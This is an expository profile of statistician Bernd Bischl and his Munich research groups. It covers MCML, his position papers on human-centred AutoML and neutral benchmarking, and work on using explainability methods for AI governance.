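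An analyst who looked only at the small trees could therefore conclude that this feature was decisive or irrelevant, depending on the tree. The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because the dataset has several yes-or-no features derived from the same count of prior offenses, and shuffling one of them can produce contradictory records, as with height and weight. But models can also rely on different features from this group, so some disagreement is to be expected. Ewald and colleagues found that importance varied with the type of model on all the datasets, though by different amounts. They tried only the 5% tolerance, and a stricter one might leave a single type of model in the set.

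### Explaining an optimizer to the person using it

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, applied interpretability to Bayesian optimization, which searches for good settings by proposing ones to try. A person can reject or change a proposal but normally gets no reason for it. The paper's example was a back exosuit, a wearable device that assists the back and has to be adjusted to each person.

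The optimizer in the study chose the combination of settings with the lowest value of m − λs, where m is the predicted value of the objective being minimized, s is the uncertainty of that prediction and λ controls how much the search favors uncertain combinations. The team divided m − λs among the settings using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A setting's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the settings could be added. Because the formula is a difference, each setting's share also splits into a part for the prediction and a part for the uncertainty.

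The user can then see whether the program proposes strong support because it expects this to work well or because it has little data on it. In the second case, someone who knows that strong support will be uncomfortable can overrule the proposal and save a trial. In simulations based on data from a real exosuit, human-optimizer teams with these explanations came closer to the best settings than teams without them. Because the personalization was simulated, the result is weaker evidence of how well people would use the explanations during an actual fitting.

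## What does he lead in Munich, and what has he said publicly about AI?

Bischl's chair has ten research groups, one of which works on interpretable machine learning. He also heads the Munich branch of a Fraunhofer center that works with Bavarian companies. He is one of four directors of MCML, which he has helped lead since it launched in January 2019.

### The chair and the ADA Lovelace Center

The Chair of Statistical Learning and Data Science grew out of a working group for computational statistics. According to LMU Munich, the group's fourth doctoral student arrived in July 2016. By May 2020, when the group became a chair, Bischl headed nine postdocs, 26 doctoral candidates and numerous student assistants. Some doctoral projects had partners outside statistics. One project with a Helmholtz researcher was about designing personalized cancer vaccines, and another with the carmaker Audi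 was about human-machine interfaces.

LMU Munich now lists ten groups, each led by at least one postdoc. Three continue the work on AutoML, interpretability and benchmarking. The others cover boosting, causal and fair machine learning, survival analysis, methods beyond supervised learning, natural language processing, probabilistic and deep learning, and research software. Bischl's recent papers cover a similar range. MCML lists one from 2025 on what fairness means, written with Ludwig Bothmann and K. Peters. Another, written with Yawei Li, David Rügamer and Mina Rezaei, is about calibrating language models so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

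The chair's Machine Learning Consulting Unit advises scientists from LMU, MCML and elsewhere on applying machine learning methods and evaluating the results. In *Munich Center for Machine Learning*, a set of slides for a Munich conference, Bischl (2023) also described the unit as an incubator for joint research with the applied sciences and mentioned projects with industry.

Bischl leads the Munich branch of the ADA Lovelace Center for Analytics, Data and Applications, part of the German applied research organization Fraunhofer. The center mainly supports businesses in Bavaria, especially small and medium-sized ones. He seems to share the job, since MCML's *Board of Directors* describes his LMU colleague Thomas Seidl as co-directing the center at LMU. In 2019, Jann Goschenhofer began a doctorate in close cooperation with the center, on model uncertainty and learning from partly labeled data.

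### The Munich Center for Machine Learning

LMU and the Technical University of Munich (TUM) founded MCML in 2018 as one of six national competence centers for AI. Bischl, Seidl and Daniel Cremers of TUM launched it in January 2019 with fifteen research teams.

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research first funded the center as a temporary project. After a positive evaluation, the federal government and Bavaria made the funding permanent in July 2022. LMU Munich's *Great success for AI research in Munich* (2022) put MCML's share at 19.6 million euros a year, out of up to 100 million for all the centers made permanent. Mario Brandenburg, a state secretary at the ministry, said permanent funding would let researchers plan ahead and take on longer, more complex research. He also expected the centers to produce start-ups and put results into use more quickly.

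According to MCML, the center now has more than 70 principal investigators and associates and over 350 junior members. Albrecht's *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)* gives about 60 professors and over 330 junior researchers, while TUM's *Munich Center for Machine Learning* gives more than 40 research groups. The figures probably date from different years, and they don't all measure the same thing.

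MCML divides its research into three broad areas, which are split into eleven smaller ones. The first is the foundations of machine learning, which includes explainability and most of Bischl's work. The second is perception, vision and language, and the third is machine learning for particular fields, such as medicine, physics and the social sciences.

Cremers holds TUM's chair for computer vision and AI. Seidl, who specializes in data mining, is the center's spokesperson. The fourth director is Daniel Rückert, who works on AI in medicine at TUM. The directors guide the center's strategy together with two managing directors, Elke Achtert at LMU and Alexandra Stang at TUM, who handle administration.

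### What Bischl has said himself

Most of Bischl's published statements are short, and he made several as a representative of MCML. At its launch in 2019, he named automated modeling, open-source software and explainability, all subjects of his research, as the keys to bringing machine learning into everyday practice. He added that Germany had to give its citizens enough training in statistics, data analysis and the use of algorithms. By then he had helped to found the Munich R Courses and LMU's certificate program in data science. In the winter of 2023, LMU started a minor in AI for students who are not computer scientists.

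When MCML's funding became permanent, Bischl said that attracting and keeping the best people was a top priority, and that independent research positions would prepare young scientists for academic careers. Matthias Feurer, his co-author on overtuning, holds one of the center's Thomas Bayes Fellowships, which focus on teaching.

In his 2023 slides, Bischl argues for studying interpretability because models are black boxes and explanations can "increase trust". More trust helps only if the model is trustworthy. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns that even state-of-the-art methods often produce wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations. A plausible explanation of a bad model could leave its users worse off than no explanation. Bischl was aware of the problem. He warns in the same slides that feature effects mislead when features interact,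 so "increase trust" was probably shorthand for a more careful view.

In May 2023, Bischl commented on whether open-source language models could compete with ChatGPT, in a set of expert statements that Science Media Center Germany collected for journalists. No headline among the news items that MCML tagged with his name between April 2023 and July 2026 mentions catastrophic AI risk, alignment, AI regulation or an open letter.

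### How much to automate

Bischl's longer arguments are in papers he wrote with others, including two position papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. He is the last author listed on both, which usually indicates a senior researcher. He evidently supports the arguments, but the wording can't be credited to him alone.

One of the papers is about AutoML, which he had presented in 2019 as a way into everyday practice. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that AutoML research has concentrated on finding accurate models quickly and neglected the people who use them. A biologist may want to contribute knowledge about genes that is hard to write as a formula. A bank employee has to satisfy rules on interpretability. A data scientist wants to hand over the repetitive work but stay in control. A program that runs once and returns a single model suits none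 of them well, partly because people often notice a requirement only when they see a result that doesn't meet it.

Lindauer and colleagues support this with several user studies. In one, participants built models by hand for higher-stakes projects because the AutoML tools were too hard to interpret. In another, practitioners preferred grid or random search to Bayesian optimization, largely because the simpler methods were easier to fit into their work.

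The nine co-authors want AutoML tools to explain the final model, the learning algorithm, the choices made during the search, and why one AutoML system does better than another. The search is hard to explain because an efficient search tries many promising settings and few poor ones, so a curve showing how a hyperparameter affects the error is unreliable where it tried few settings. Bischl's group had already developed a method for this problem, which his 2023 slides summarize. It divides the hyperparameter space into regions of similar uncertainty and draws uncertainty bands around the curves.

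Users should also be able to steer the search. They could suggest where good settings are likely to be, or change the search space after seeing the first results. Someone who can't express a goal as a formula could say which of two candidate models is better, and the program would learn the goal from many such answers. Lindauer and colleagues also suggest language models as an interface for people who don't program.

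The main objection is that all this takes up experts' time, which AutoML was meant to save. Suppose an expert needs one hour to set up an automated search. If the first four results each break an unwritten requirement, the expert sets up five searches, which takes five hours. An interactive search with two one-hour check-ins takes three hours, including setup. But if the first automated result would have been good enough, interaction triples the time the expert spends.

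Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge the burden on people, but argue that expertise and automation complement each other, so combining them won't make the process more expensive overall. This seems plausible for projects with vague requirements, but less so for routine tuning. Too much information can also overwhelm people, as it did some who tried XAutoML, a tool for explaining AutoML results.

Full automation has its own risk, since users with little knowledge of machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood the models AutoML produced. Lindauer and colleagues expect more transparent tools to help. But people who misread an explanation could become more overconfident, so the tools would also have to be tested for this effect.

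The paper also forecasts that AutoML systems are unlikely to make a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, "anytime soon" without close human involvement, but that they will speed up research by running thousands of small, cheap experiments. This forecast was written in 2024 about the AutoML of the time. AI systems have taken on much more research since then, so the forecast is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

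### What counts as evidence that a method works

In a short statement for LMU's Open Science Center, Bischl mentions his publications on proper benchmarking and his part in founding OpenML. The second position paper, *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024), makes the case for such work at length. It argues that machine learning researchers often present exploratory experiments as if they were confirmatory. Exploratory research looks for patterns and ideas, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis, with both the hypothesis and the study design fixed in advance.

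Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new one. The researchers know their own method better than the others, they choose the datasets, and they have a better chance of publishing if their method performs best. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of survival prediction in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could get almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets, the performance measure and how the results were averaged.

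Adding a significance test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of a method, none really better than the old one, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one variant looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only the winning variant will look like a successful test of a hypothesis.

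Herrmann and colleagues list several findings that didn't hold up. For example, LSTMs, an older type of neural network, beat more recent models once researchers regularized them properly. A review of clinical prediction models found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression, a much simpler method. These are selected cases, and the ten co-authors say nobody knows how much published research would fail to replicate.

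They recommend more replications and more experiments that aim to understand a method rather than beat a record. They also want neutral comparisons, in which researchers compare existing methods that they all know roughly equally well, using a design fixed beforehand. Conferences would have to accept such papers, which reviewers often reject as unoriginal. Shared infrastructure such as OpenML would make the work easier.

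Bischl has since co-written a neutral comparison, a large study of survival models published in *Bioinformatics* in April 2026. By the earlier paper's reasoning, his group's comparison of mlr3mbo with rival optimizers counts as exploratory rather than neutral, because mlr3mbo's developers ran it.

Even neutral studies have a serious problem. Nobody has defined the population of datasets that a benchmark is supposed to represent, so researchers can't sample it randomly as a pollster samples voters. If a method wins on 30 public datasets, they have no formal basis for concluding that it will win on a particular hospital's records. Herrmann and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They accept that machine learning may not be mature enough for strict confirmation and settle for a rougher kind, which other researchers then have to repeat and reassess. This weakens their remedy, but a neutral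 study still removes the bias that comes from testing one's own method.

Herrmann and colleagues grant that the engineering approach, with its competition on benchmarks, has greatly improved applications. They don't want to end it, but they want other kinds of experiment to count as well.

### Explanations as a tool of oversight

Explaining models has also become a legal matter. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) point out in *From Regulation to Interaction* that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires that users can appropriately interpret the output of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires human oversight that prevents people from relying too much on such systems.

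Bischl is the fourth of five authors on *Technical Considerations for XAI in AI Governance* (2025), a paper about using explanation methods for such purposes, written for readers without technical training. Dandl, Ewald and colleagues warn that people who overlook the technical details of these methods can draw the wrong conclusions. In their example, a model reads applicants' CVs and automatically invites some applicants to job interviews, and an analyst then explains the model with feature importance scores.

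Years of experience rise with age, so the model could favor one age group without using age at all. An auditor who sees a low score for age might wrongly conclude that the model treats all ages alike. The auditor would need to know what the score measures before drawing a legal conclusion from it.

The paper appeared at a workshop on private AI governance held in Copenhagen on December 7, 2025, according to EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* (2025). The program listed people from the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. EurIPS's *Call for papers* (2025) described private governance as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

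Dandl and colleagues want to bring the demands of governance and the available methods closer together. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* casts doubt on whether careful use is enough. It argues that every method can fail in several ways and that none is clearly better than the others. It also warns that companies may produce explanations only to comply on paper unless lawmakers say clearly what they expect and take the technical limits into account. Both papers accept that explanations can mislead, but Dandl and colleagues put more emphasis on teaching people to use the methods properly, while *False Sense of Security* puts more on changing the rules.

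Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, think the design of an explanation should start from who needs it, what they need explained and how to present it. A rejected applicant probably wants to know what counted against them and whether they can challenge it. They can't learn that from importance scores for the whole model, even if the analyst has calculated the scores correctly. Those scores are more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on in general.

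Companies still have to decide which explanation method to use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) propose having experts assess each method's properties and combining their assessments into a compliance score for a particular regulation. This would give practitioners a concrete basis for choosing. But a method with a high score can still mislead if an analyst applies it to strongly correlated features, so companies would also need to check each application.
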